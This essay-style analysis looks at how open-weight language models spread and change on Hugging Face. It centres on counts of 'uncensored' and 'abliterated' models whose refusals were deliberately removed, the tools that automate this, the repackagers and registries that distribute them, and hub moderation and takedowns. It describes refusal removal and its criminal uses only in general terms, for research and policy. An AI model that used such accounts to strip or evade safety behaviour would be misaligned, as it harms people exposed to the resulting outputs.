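A trait can become more common in a family in two ways. Models with the trait may have more descendants, or children may tend to acquire it whatever their parents were like. Suppose 15% of the children of restrictively licensed models are released under a permissive licence, no children switch in the other direction, and every model has the same number of children. The share with a restrictive licence falls from 100% to 61% in three generations, even though nobody preferred one model to another.

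Laufer and colleagues describe the drifts towards permissive licences and shorter model cards as responses to "environmental pressures", which suggests that models with these traits are copied more. But they measured how traits change between parent and child, and did not test whether children with permissive licences or short cards went on to have more descendants. For documentation, there is some evidence that users do not favour short cards. Wu and colleagues found that popular models have longer cards, more code examples and more links to research papers. Well-known developers both write more and attract more users, so length may not cause popularity. Still, if users were driving the trend towards shorter cards, one would expect popular models to have short ones. Haste and automatic templates are a better explanation.

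Some breeding is deliberate. *Darwin Family* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program at the company VIDRAFT that tries many ways of merging two parent models, scores the results on reasoning tests and keeps the best. The company has used the merged models as parents for further merges. By its own measurements, its main model scored 86.9% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 86.2% for the better parent. A human chose the parents and the criterion, and can stop the program. VIDRAFT is a breeder in the full sense that Boudry and Friederich require, because it has a plan for the lineage as well as control over each copy.

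The licence and language drifts had no such plan behind them. Licences across Hugging Face became looser and documentation thinner because of many people's preferences and their software's defaults. In most cases, though, a person decided to make and upload the derivative, and may have chosen its licence with care, so the first of the four tests, whether a human chooses each copy, is mostly met.

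The family trees are also a poor guide to dangerous behaviour, because the translator could fill in every field correctly and still pass on a version of Heron with weakened refusals.

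## Testing what holders select for: uncensored models

Unlike the translator, who weakened Heron's refusals by accident, people who make uncensored models weaken refusals on purpose. They usually say so in the model's name, so researchers can find these models by searching a hub. The models are also the clearest test of whether holders undo what developers intended. If most holders dislike refusals, uncensored versions should gradually replace the ordinary ones.

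### Three counts that measure different things

Since August 2025, three teams have counted the uncensored language models on Hugging Face. Their totals are 11,598, 8,608 and 3,471.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, reported the highest count, 11,598 uncensored models. Their classifier relies on a model's parent and training data. A model is likely to be uncensored if its parent is, or if its maker trained it on data known to be harmful, even if its page doesn't mention it. The team describes the 11,598 as coming from more than 700,000 models on the hub, but it ran the classifier on only 17,104, most of them found by searching for words like "uncensored". The count therefore doesn't show how common such models are.

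Their definition covers any model without effective safeguards, whether or not somebody removed them. Mistral's first model qualifies because it never had any. Seven models released by their original developers, three from Mistral and four older ones, account for about 40% of all downloads in the collection. No holder removed safeguards to make them. Another 8,647 models, three quarters of the collection, are compressed copies.

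*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 models from 1,303 accounts through a keyword search in September 2025. The keywords included "unlock" and "roleplay", so the search also caught models that nobody had modified to remove refusals. More than half the models are copies in GGUF, a format for running models on home computers.

The lowest total comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. The company searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This gave 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 sorted them and rejected 30% as false hits. The rest were 3,471 originals (models whose maker had intentionally changed the safety behaviour), 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 training datasets. Nobody compared GPT-5's decisions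 with human ones, so its error rate is unknown. The study leaves out other hubs and private models, and it counts pages, so the same weights uploaded twice count as two models.

The totals are much closer once they cover the same things. Without compressed copies and merges, Lin and colleagues' collection shrinks to about 2,200 models in July 2025. At its average monthly rate, 10a Labs' count would have reached about 1,600 originals by then. Lin and colleagues also included models from before 2024 and models that never had refusals, which can explain the other 600. Similar exclusions would leave about 4,000 models in Sokhansanj's data, but these still include role-play models and copies in other compressed formats. So the hub has a few thousand distinct uncensored models among nearly three million.

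The label "uncensored" is mostly accurate. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five ordinary ones. The altered models complied with 80% on average, and the ordinary ones with 19%. Lin and colleagues tested a larger sample with different requests, and found that uncensored models answered 69% and censored ones 23%. Uncensored models therefore still decline some harmful requests, and ordinary open-weight models grant about one in five. But someone who picks an uncensored model by name gets roughly what they expect, so the traits that matter are easier to see before copying than they were with the translator's adapter.

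### Output after an automated tool appeared

In the 22 months to October 2025, 10a Labs counted an average of about 89 new original uncensored models a month. Late that year, the software developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released a free tool that automates the removal of refusals. Over the next four and a half months, the average rose to about 338 a month, and the number of accounts that had published at least one original model rose from about 640 to 1,055.

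The tool accounts for most of the increase but probably not all of it. 10a Labs attributes 54% of originals in early 2026 to the tool, or about 185 a month. The other 155 or so a month are still well above the earlier average of 89, though some of them may also come from the tool, since 21% of originals have no information about the method. The monthly number may also have been growing during the 22 months covered by the earlier average. Sokhansanj noticed that uploads tend to jump after a major developer releases a new model, so release timing may have contributed.

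Journalists found a larger increase in "abliterated" models, whose weights have been edited directly to suppress refusals without further training. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of them in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. The 6,000 must include many repackaged copies, because 10a Labs had found only 3,471 original uncensored models, made by any method, two months earlier. The increase also partly reflects a change of method, since people who once removed refusals by fine-tuning could switch to abliteration.

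In 10a Labs' data, 61% of makers published only one uncensored model, while 22 accounts made 31% of all originals. One account that used the automated tool altered models from 72 base families in 79 days. An account like that could make an uncensored Heron without anyone asking for it.

### Who makes them and why

Lin and colleagues sorted the models by the purposes that uploaders gave in tags and descriptions. The most common was uncensored output in general, at 44%. Adult role-play appeared in 30%, offensive cybersecurity in less than 4%, and medical advice or anatomy in about 3%. A model could have several purposes. Compressed copies count separately, so popular models affect these percentages more than obscure ones. The team calls all these purposes malicious, which seems harsh for medical advice.

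The r/LocalLLaMA posts that Lee and colleagues read give some of the reasons behind the tags. Some people wanted to write horror stories. Others defended erotic role-play as a safer outlet than conventional pornography. Members who resented companies' filters wanted to set their own standards, and one compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut".

Weidmann has a political reason. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and he fears that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, the models would entrench their power. He also regards AI as a tool like a search engine, which some people will inevitably misuse.

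Security work is another reason to choose an uncensored model. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their own systems, need the same help as criminal hackers, and a cautious model may refuse both. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails help with security research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, of a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said that police could use such a model to simulate possible attacks.

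The same report's evidence of crime is anecdotal. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Weidmann's tool to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Hunter worries less about the information than about the tone, because some of these models respond enthusiastically to plans for violence, which could push an isolated person further. Role-play can be criminal too. Lin and colleagues describe a service that runs on uncensored models and has over 14,000 active users. Others had reported it for role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse.

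10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that use uncensored models. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, a category that covers hacking, fraud, malware and content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, and the rest as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues had two people review each of 229 programs and judged 14 (6%) malicious, all of them for adult role-play or storytelling.

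The teams' search methods probably explain part of the difference. Lin and colleagues searched for model names, while 10a Labs also searched for types of application, which can turn up more hacking tools. Judgement also affects the counts, because the same program can probe a client's network or a stranger's. Neither percentage measures the share of holders who are criminals. The programs in 10a Labs' data average only seven stars, GitHub's version of likes, so most probably have few users. Fraudsters also have little reason to publish their code.

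### A removal that many would approve of

DeepSeek's R1 model, which was trained in China, avoided many questions that are politically sensitive there. In early 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version altered to answer them.

Models from outside China also decline political questions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a comparison of how often models refuse to answer questions about political figures, found that some refusals from DeepSeek and Google's Gemini were error messages, which probably came from filters around the service. Other refusals were part of the text the model generated, most often with Qwen, Mistral's models and Russia's YandexGPT. Only changing the weights, as Perplexity did, can reliably remove these refusals. Some of them were harmless, though, because the response only stated that the model had no information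 about the person.

Lin and colleagues include R1 1776 in their collection, so it is counted with models made for scams. It had 2,167 likes, more than any other model there except Mistral's first. Like the other makers, Perplexity undid something the developer had trained into the model. Many people would still call the change an improvement and be glad that DeepSeek couldn't prevent it. The number of uncensored models measures how often holders override developers, and whether that is good or bad depends on what the developer wanted.

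### Whether holders want them

Automation makes it so easy to produce another uncensored version of a model that the number of versions can grow without much demand. The obvious way to check demand is to compare their downloads with those of the unaltered models they were made from.

By September 2025, the models in Sokhansanj's collection had 43.1 million downloads, with figures missing for about a tenth of the models. A single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) reported over 750 million downloads in 2025 for the smaller Qwen2.5 models and over 500 million for Llama 3.1 and 3.2. Llama and Qwen are also the most common parents of uncensored models. The uncensored models' downloads equal about 3% of these 1.25 billion, and about 1.4% of the 3 billion that Lambert and Brand counted for leading open language models. The periods don't match exactly,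 and Sokhansanj's total includes role-play models that may still refuse, but the order of magnitude is clear.

Automatic requests could distort the comparison, because testing systems tend to load standard models. But even if nine in ten of the 1.25 billion ordinary downloads were automatic and none of the 43.1 million uncensored ones were, ordinary versions would still make up about three-quarters of the remaining downloads. That assumption is extreme, since people's programs also download uncensored models repeatedly. All these figures exclude downloads through Ollama's own library, which 10a Labs found especially important for uncensored models.

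Most people who want an altered model want something other than the removal of refusals. In Longpre and colleagues' data, fine-tuned models of all kinds accounted for 21% of downloads. Some uncensored models are still very popular. In June 2026, an uncensored version of one of Google's Gemma 4 models had 437,000 downloads on Hugging Face's list, slightly more than a speech-recognition model that Cohere had released that spring. Another uncensored Gemma 4 model on the list had about 5,000.

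Requests are more direct evidence of demand. The largest repackager of uncensored models lets the public request conversions, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions, or roughly 115 a month over the period 10a Labs studied. The company concludes that repackagers like this one respond to user requests as well as to makers' releases. This is plausible, but 10a Labs doesn't report how many of the requests were for uncensored models. It puts the uncensored share of the account's output at 80%. Its comparable figure for another repackager is 6%, but 364 uncensored models out of more than 26,000 would be 1.4%, so these percentages may be unreliable.

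Companies have seen some demand too. Venice.ai, which sells access to many models, commissioned an uncensored one from a well-known maker and charges for its use. But when Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter in October 2025, only one of its 529 models was uncensored. Hosting companies have reputations to protect, so the low number may reflect caution as much as a lack of customers.

The number of GitHub programs using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise started in mid-2025, before Weidmann's tool came out, when uncensored models were becoming easier to install through Ollama. So convenience mattered more to these programmers than the number of uncensored models available.

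Dislike of refusals goes well beyond people who download uncensored models. In a survey of about 900 people, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 13% reported getting round a chatbot's restrictions to get specific information, and similar shares did it for entertainment or to explore the chatbot's limits. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment on how people react to safeguards, flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial answers drew the least negative. The way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in participants' ethical judgements, while the user's intent explained almost none.

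So developers could reduce demand for uncensored models by making their own models refuse less bluntly or less often. When r/LocalLLaMA members listed features they wanted in a future Gemma model, one was looser content filters. If Google agreed, fewer people would need an uncensored Gemma, but all Gemma users would have a model that refuses less. Holders' preferences can therefore affect refusals through the next base model as well as through derivatives, and counting uncensored models would not detect the change in the base model.

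### Two ways the share could develop

Suppose 2% of the copies of Heron in use are uncensored. In the first model, every holder is slightly more likely to pass on an uncensored copy than an ordinary one, so uncensored copies multiply 10% faster in each round of copying. There is one uncensored copy for every 49 ordinary ones at the start, and the ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. After n rounds the uncensored share is

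0.02 × 1.1ⁿ ÷ (0.02 × 1.1ⁿ + 0.98).

It reaches one half when 1.1ⁿ passes 49, which happens in round 41. After that the ordinary version gradually disappears.

In the second model, holders differ in what they want. A fixed 5% want an uncensored copy and the other 95% don't. In each round, a quarter of holders replace their copy and choose according to their own taste. The share is then

0.05 − 0.03 × 0.75ⁿ.

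It rises towards 5% and stays there, however long the process continues.

| Rounds | Uncensored copies multiply 10% faster | A fixed 5% of holders want them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| 41 | 50.4% | 5.0% |
| 60 | 86.1% | 5.0% |

After ten rounds the two models give nearly the same share, so a single measurement of about 5% would fit both. The length of a round also matters. If people choose again every month, 41 rounds take less than three and a half years. If they choose once a year, the ordinary version would keep its majority for four decades.

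The available data look more like a fixed minority than a growing one. Uncensored models had been appearing in increasing numbers since April 2023, but in September 2025 they probably accounted for a low single-digit percentage of downloads. They made up about 0.4% of the models on Hugging Face then and 0.5% in early 2026, although Weidmann's tool had multiplied the output of original uncensored models in between. The two Hugging Face figures come from different teams with different definitions, so they can rule out a surge but not slow growth.

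The reasons people give also fit this model better. Someone who writes erotic fiction notices refusals all the time, while the translator may never get one and gains nothing from switching. A steady 10% advantage would require holders in general to mildly prefer uncensored copies and accept any loss of quality. In Sokhansanj's test, about 3% of the altered models' responses were errors or nonsense, compared with none from the ordinary models. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* notes that removing refusals can measurably degrade a model's performance, especially at frontier scale.

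The 5% could rise if easier tools and installation brought in people who mildly dislike refusals but wouldn't have gone to any trouble to avoid them. The share might then settle at 8% or 15%, but while it was rising, this would look much like the first model. Hugging Face could tell the two apart by counting how many different accounts download uncensored models and their parents each month, and publishing the ratio.

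### Persisting and prevailing

A version of a model persists as long as somebody keeps a copy that others can get, and it prevails if most people who choose a model end up with it. Uncensored models clearly persist, but there is little sign that they are prevailing. This supports Boudry's view that many breeders with different tastes produce variety. It is less reassuring about safety, because a 5% share of the estimated 3 to 15 million active holders would be 150,000 to 750,000 people.

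The distinction matters little for harms that need only one copy, such as help with a weapon. But the default matters for a lonely teenager who types something alarming into whatever model is on the family computer, and that model usually still has the developer's refusals.

These counts also leave out models like the translator's, whose refusals were weakened by accident. Fine-tuned models account for about a fifth of downloads, so such models could be more common than uncensored ones. People who choose a model for its good Swahili would then spread its weakened refusals too. Someone could check this by sending unsafe requests to the few hundred most downloaded fine-tunes and to their parent models. The cost would be modest, since Sokhansanj ran 50 requests on 25 models with a single rented machine.

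## Finding where copies pass through few hands

Many people who run an uncensored model get it from someone other than its maker, and a few intermediaries handle a large share of the copies. Those intermediaries may now control how the models spread, although people who hold either of the main views of open weights assume that many separate holders decide about copying.

### From maker to application

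Suppose someone removes Heron's refusals and uploads the result. A repackager compresses it for home computers. A registry then lists the smaller file. Programs such as Ollama fetch models by name from this catalogue, so one command downloads and starts the model. A programmer builds a chatbot that loads the model by its registry name. The chatbot's users may never learn that it runs on a version of Heron.

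Lin and colleagues traced one such chain. Muah.AI, the role-play service with over 14,000 active users, ran two compressed copies of models from Dolphin, a well-known uncensored family. Muah.AI had renamed them "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)", and the researchers identified them from users' discussions on Discord. Other applications hide the model behind a chat window. 10a Labs found 110 programs that connect uncensored models to the messaging service Telegram.

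Makers and repackagers are mostly different people. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 makers and 1,011 repackagers on Hugging Face, and only 24% of the makers also repackaged. It saw no sign that the two groups coordinate, since repackagers take models from makers' public pages. Originals averaged 2.4 repackaged copies each, but those from popular makers had far more. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals from one maker, huihui-ai, or more than nine each, compared with about two for everyone else's originals.

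### The effective number of repackagers

The 1,011 repackagers produced 8,164 copies, and three accounts made 52% of them. That percentage doesn't show whether the three are similar in size or one is much larger than the others. A fuller measure is the effective number of repackagers, which is the number of equal-sized ones that would give the same concentration:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares).

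If four accounts each made a quarter of the copies, the squared shares would add up to 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, and the effective number would be 4. Small accounts barely affect the result because their squared shares are tiny. 10a Labs published the totals for the five largest accounts.

| Account | Copies | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 35.6% | 0.1266 |
| Triangle104 | 936 | 11.5% | 0.0131 |
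| A student developer's account | 364 | 4.5% | 0.0020 |
| mlx-community | 218 | 2.7% | 0.0007 |
| tensorblock | 127 | 1.6% | 0.0002 |
| About 1,006 others | 3,614 | 44.3% | 0.0002 to 0.0069 |

The last row is a range because the smaller accounts could be nearly equal or quite uneven. The total is between 0.143 and 0.150, so the effective number is between 6.7 and 7.0. Copying among the 1,011 repackagers is about as concentrated as if seven accounts had made equal shares of the copies. Seven may be too many, because the student claims to be part of "Team mradermacher". If the two accounts are one operation, it made 40% of the copies, and the effective number falls to about 5.6.

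The estimate for makers is rougher because 10a Labs gives few individual totals. If the 22 accounts that made 31% of the originals, apart from huihui-ai, published similar numbers of models, the effective number of makers is about 150. On that estimate, repackaging is around twenty times as concentrated as making uncensored models.

These are shares of pages, while Longpre and colleagues measured shares of downloads, though for open models of every kind. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the repackager lmstudio-community had the most downloads, with 16.4%, followed by DeepSeek with 9.6%. The lmstudio-community account shares its name with the program LM Studio, so many of its downloads may come from people who took the version the program offered them. Two other repackagers, comfy and mlx-community, had 5.4% and 2.6%, which brings the three repackagers' share to almost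 a quarter.

Calculated from the published shares, the effective number of publishers by downloads was between 18 and 22. Publishing is much less concentrated than the repackaging of uncensored models, but this is still a small number for a site with millions of models. Longpre and colleagues compare the repackagers to cloud providers and argue that they influence which models typical users can reach. Downloads on the hub were already concentrated before late 2022, when Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40% to 60% of them. Concentration then fell for about two years and began to rise again in 2025.

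### How much repackagers choose

The hobbyist in Brazil chose Heron, a precision and a name. The largest repackagers publish too quickly to spend much time on such choices. Mradermacher used a partly automated system to publish its 2,905 uncensored copies in about 26 months, or between three and four a day. The student's account has published more than 26,000 models of all kinds. Nobody can test that many models for dangerous behaviour by hand, and 10a Labs describes no automatic test.

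A person still starts most of these copies, often by posting on mradermacher's request page. The copies pass the test of whether a human chooses each one, but only weakly, because a model can be requested and converted without anyone knowing more about it than its name. They do badly on the test of whether that human can see the traits that matter. If someone requested the translator's Heron, its weakened refusals would be copied without anyone noticing.

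Some repackagers choose which models to copy. Triangle104 looked for models with uncensoring keywords in their names or descriptions, so its choices increased the number of uncensored copies. Mlx-community, a group of about 4,000 members, converts models for Apple's processors, and tensorblock is a three-person conversion service. Both probably care mainly about whether a model runs, and they have no obvious reason to care whether it refuses requests.

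### Registries and the Dolphin family

10a Labs also read the introductory pages of the 1,643 GitHub programs that use uncensored models. Of these pages, 43% mention Ollama, 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face, and at least 43% mention neither. The Ollama figure overstates its power as a registry, because Ollama also runs models, and a programmer may mention it for that reason but load a file from somewhere else.

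The Dolphin family is better evidence that registries matter. It powers 499 of the programs, or 30%, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama's registry, where a programmer can install a Dolphin model with one command. Dolphin's creator is also unusually productive, with 1,566 pages on Hugging Face, some of them for compressed versions of the models. So one creator, who also repackages models, and one registry probably influenced hundreds of programmers who never compared the thousands of alternatives.

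Huihui-ai's models power only 109 programs, but these have 4,264 of the roughly 11,600 stars in the collection. Developers of popular projects, many of them Chinese-language chatbots, seem to have looked beyond Ollama's most convenient option. Developers also make important choices after picking a model. One GitHub user built two hacking tools on a Dolphin model by writing instructions and connecting other software, without changing the weights.

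### Venice.ai's commissioned model

One Dolphin model shows how commercial companies use the same channels as hobbyists. Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commissioned Dolphin's creator to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model with 24 billion weights. The creator fine-tuned it and edited its weights to suppress refusals. Venice reported that the result refused only 2.2% of requests. That figure needs checking, because independent tests of other uncensored models, using different questions, found that they failed to comply with between a fifth and a third of unsafe requests.

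Community accounts, including Mradermacher and Triangle104, then made 73 repackaged copies in four formats, about 30 times the average number for an uncensored model. On GitHub, 77 programs use either the model or Venice's service. They include chatbots, coding assistants and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals advertised on underground forums.

Venice chose the maker, the base model and the criterion, so it has a better claim to be a breeder than most hobbyists do. But its control over use depends on how people reach the model. The company can close the account of a customer who uses its service for fraud, but someone who runs one of the 73 copies doesn't have an account. 10a Labs doesn't say how many of the 77 programs belong to each group, which would show how much influence Venice kept.

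Venice also uses hobbyists' work. It sells a version of the Chinese model GLM 4.7 Flash whose refusals were removed with Weidmann's free tool. It charges $0.50 per million input tokens for an uncensored role-play model and $0.20 for its general uncensored one. The Dolphin model's maker, the repackagers, the hub and Venice could each have declined to pass the model on. Each had a reason to pass it on, whether money, popularity or a principle about openness, and none had to consider what the others would do.

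### What Hugging Face forbids

A hub has more power than a repackager because it can remove anyone's page. *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, from the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas, lists some of what Hugging Face prohibits: sexual content involving minors, non-consensual sexual content, other people's private information and intellectual property infringement. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must also take steps beforehand to reduce the risk of misuse for child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The company can remove content and suspend accounts, and users can complain to its legal department. It may also act case by case against risks outside its list, but ConductAtlas notes that the clause doesn't define the criteria or the process.

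Lin and colleagues treat publishing any uncensored model as a breach of this policy. Hugging Face evidently reads it more narrowly, since it hosts thousands of such models. The company relies largely on users to report problems. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a button for flagging content and a "Not For All Audiences" tag, meant to keep visitors from seeing violent and sexual material they hadn't asked for.

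In July 2025, 1,916 (16.5%) of the 11,598 uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified had the "Not-For-All-Audiences" tag. The researchers present the tag as a sign that Hugging Face had found a violation. But uploaders write the description that contains the tag, and staff can also ask for it, as no-mad did on one repository's page in *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*. The 16.5% is therefore the share of models with a warning, and nobody knows how many of the warnings came from moderators. Adult role-play was a stated purpose of 3,446 of the models. Even if every tagged model was one of these, at least 1,530 role-play models had no tag.

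The tag adds a warning before the page but doesn't keep anyone out. According to Hugging Face, clicking "View Content" opens the page as normal. Users can also turn the warning off in their settings. ConductAtlas calls the tag a disclosure tool rather than an access control, and says it might not satisfy a regulator concerned about children.

A partner company automatically scans models on Hugging Face for malicious code, and users can see the result before they download, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. The scan helps protect the downloader's computer but does not show whether the model could help someone harm other people. eSafety adds that users have reportedly uploaded models that can generate non-consensual sexual material, although Hugging Face says it removes models that breach its policies.

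Lin and colleagues want hubs to look for uncensored models themselves instead of waiting for complaints. Their classifier suggests this is feasible, since it was wrong about only 1% or so of language models in a balanced test. When the team questioned 84 of the models labelled uncensored, all of them proved to be uncensored. But across the hub's 700,000 language models, a 1% error rate would wrongly flag about 7,000. If there were 12,000 truly uncensored models, more than a third of the flags would be mistakes. That would be tolerable if a flag only added a warning label, but much less so if it triggered automatic deletion.

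### If the largest intermediaries refused

10a Labs calls repackaging the ecosystem's narrowest point, because action against a few repackaging accounts would affect more copies than action against a few makers. The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose the three largest repackagers had never handled uncensored models, and every compressed copy had the same 51.5% chance of coming from one of them. A model with one compressed copy would then have a 52% chance of having none. The chance would be 27% for a model with two copies and about 0.3% for a model with nine, the average for huihui-ai's originals. The refusal would therefore make obscure models harder to run but have almost no effect on popular ones.

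Other people would probably fill much of the gap. More than a thousand accounts already do the same work, and Lin and colleagues list a conversion service on Hugging Face among the tools people use. Mradermacher is large because it is quick and takes requests, and someone else could offer the same. The market is concentrated but easy to enter, which limits how much control anyone in it has.

Hubs are harder to replace, but people do move between them. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other hosts, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope. They searched by the original names, so counting renamed copies would raise the figure. Two of the hosts, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised to improve their services after hearing the results. Stricter rules on one hub can also push models to a more lenient one. After Civitai, a site for sharing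 image models, changed its policy in May 2025, it deleted at least 50,000 models made to generate likenesses of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how thousands of them reappeared on Hugging Face.

An intermediary's refusal to list a version could still affect how common it becomes, because the programmers who use uncensored models care so much about convenience. If Ollama stopped listing Dolphin, a determined fraudster would be delayed by only a few minutes, but a programmer who wanted any working model might take an ordinary one instead. Intermediaries therefore have some control over how widely a version is used, but very little over whether it remains available.

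Even this control would do some harm to lawful users. Closing the student's account to stop 364 uncensored copies would remove more than 25,000 other models. A rule against models with altered refusals would also cover Perplexity's R1 1776, which gives uncensored political answers, and the models that security testers use. A government that objected to R1 1776 could press a hub to remove it under the same rule. Narrower rules, such as one against models that make sexual images of real people, would avoid most of this harm, but someone would have to review individual models.

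Leaving the matter to the market doesn't make intermediaries neutral, though. A repackager who takes every request is following demand, including that of the few people who ask most often. In the data on uncensored models, intermediaries have mostly made popular versions easier to get, which widens any lead those versions already had.

### The sale of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the largest hub, may soon have a new owner. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). As of 4 December, the deal still needed regulators' approval (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*).

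Nvidia promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia's processors to use it. It could keep that promise and still favour its own hardware in subtler ways. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) describes a worry among social media commenters that Nvidia could arrange for models on the hub to run fastest on its own chips. Without removing anything, Nvidia could convert new models first into the formats that suit its hardware. Versions for Apple's processors, such as those from mlx-community, would then arrive later or depend on volunteers.

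Nvidia also competes with the developers whose models it would host. According to SiliconANGLE, it is already the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models. As owner, it would have an interest in which models appear first in search results or trending lists. Small changes to those rankings would be hard for outsiders to detect, and could affect how models spread more than deleting a few pages would.

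It is less clear how the sale would affect moderation of uncensored models. Nvidia earns money when people run models, regardless of what the models refuse, so it has little commercial reason to reduce copying. But it also has a reputation and assets to protect, which Boudry and Friederich consider important in making companies careful, and a scandal over material on the hub would affect a much larger company than before.

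The US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, which relies on two unnamed people. Such inquiries often end without any action. Competition authorities would normally be pleased if dissatisfied developers moved to other hubs, but this would make a hub less able to limit dangerous versions, because a rule on one site would cover fewer of the copies.

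The deal has also shown how much depends on a few executives. Jensen Huang, who made Nvidia's promises about the hub, left as chief executive on 12 November. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reported doubts about whether his successor would share his enthusiasm for open models. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, pledged to continue regardless. Huang returned on 1 December. A regulator that wanted the hub to stay neutral under the next chief executive could make the promises a binding condition of approving the purchase.

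## Testing whether a released model can be withdrawn

A hub or the developer who uploaded a model can delete its page, but this doesn't affect copies that other people have already made. Whether the model then becomes rare depends on how many copies exist, how many of their owners repost them, and how much effort people will make to find one. Since 2023, developers and hubs have removed enough models to check this against real cases.

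### Developers who tried to take a model back

In February 2023, Meta announced the language model LLaMA and offered its weights only to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone on the forum 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package. BitTorrent passes files directly between users' computers, so Meta had no central page it could ask to have removed. Users also uploaded the model to GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests.

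Meta sent GitHub a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, dated 20 March 2023, against a repository called llama-dl. Meta's agent named only that repository but said that all or most of its forks (linked copies made by other users) infringed to the same extent. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. At Hugging Face, a staff member, osanseviero, announced in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta wanted an application hosted there removed, and asked both sides to explain themselves publicly.

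Meta had a stronger legal position than developers who publish weights on purpose, but its complaints affected only the pages they named. In June 2023, two US senators wrote to the company that the leak had made the model "available to anyone, anywhere in the world" (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023).

Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, which its researchers had fine-tuned from a Mistral model. They published it in April 2024 and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours because they had forgotten to run Microsoft's required pre-release toxicity test (Android Authority reproduces the team's apology). By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to both sites (404 Media, *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*). OctoAI, a company that runs models for customers, had also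 put it on its servers. OctoAI published its own toxicity results and kept offering the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so anyone searching for WizardLM would miss it.

Runway's Hugging Face page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model's best-known page on the site, stayed up after an initial takedown request. In *Legal issue(s)*, a thread on that page, Hugging Face only flagged a possible rights dispute between Runway and Stability AI while it waited for a formal legal request. The page disappeared in August 2024, about two years after the model's release, according to *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*, a warning to other users from muhammad-mujtaba-ai.

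The reason for the removal is uncertain. AI safety experts writing in IEEE Spectrum had asked why Hugging Face hosted the model, given that its training data may have included real images of child sexual abuse, and they thought the removal was a response to their questions. But *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, ZXC172's page for an archival copy, says that Runway itself removed the model. This seems more likely, because the model soon returned to Hugging Face under almost the same name, which Hugging Face probably would not have allowed if it had objected to the model.

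A community account last updated the replacement page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, on 7 September 2024. The page showed 3.77 million downloads in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November. The figure can fall because Hugging Face displays recent downloads rather than a running total. Runway's deletion mainly inconvenienced people who had the old address. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user named aki0327 couldn't download the model for a training project and asked for access, and another forum member replied with the address of the copy.

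Meta seems to have tried again in 2026, against models whose refusals had been removed with Heretic, Weidmann's free tool. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* summarises a post by the project, which says it received a notice on Meta's behalf and deleted all Llama derivatives from the accounts it controls. The project also put a copy of its code on a German site, to depend less on any single service.

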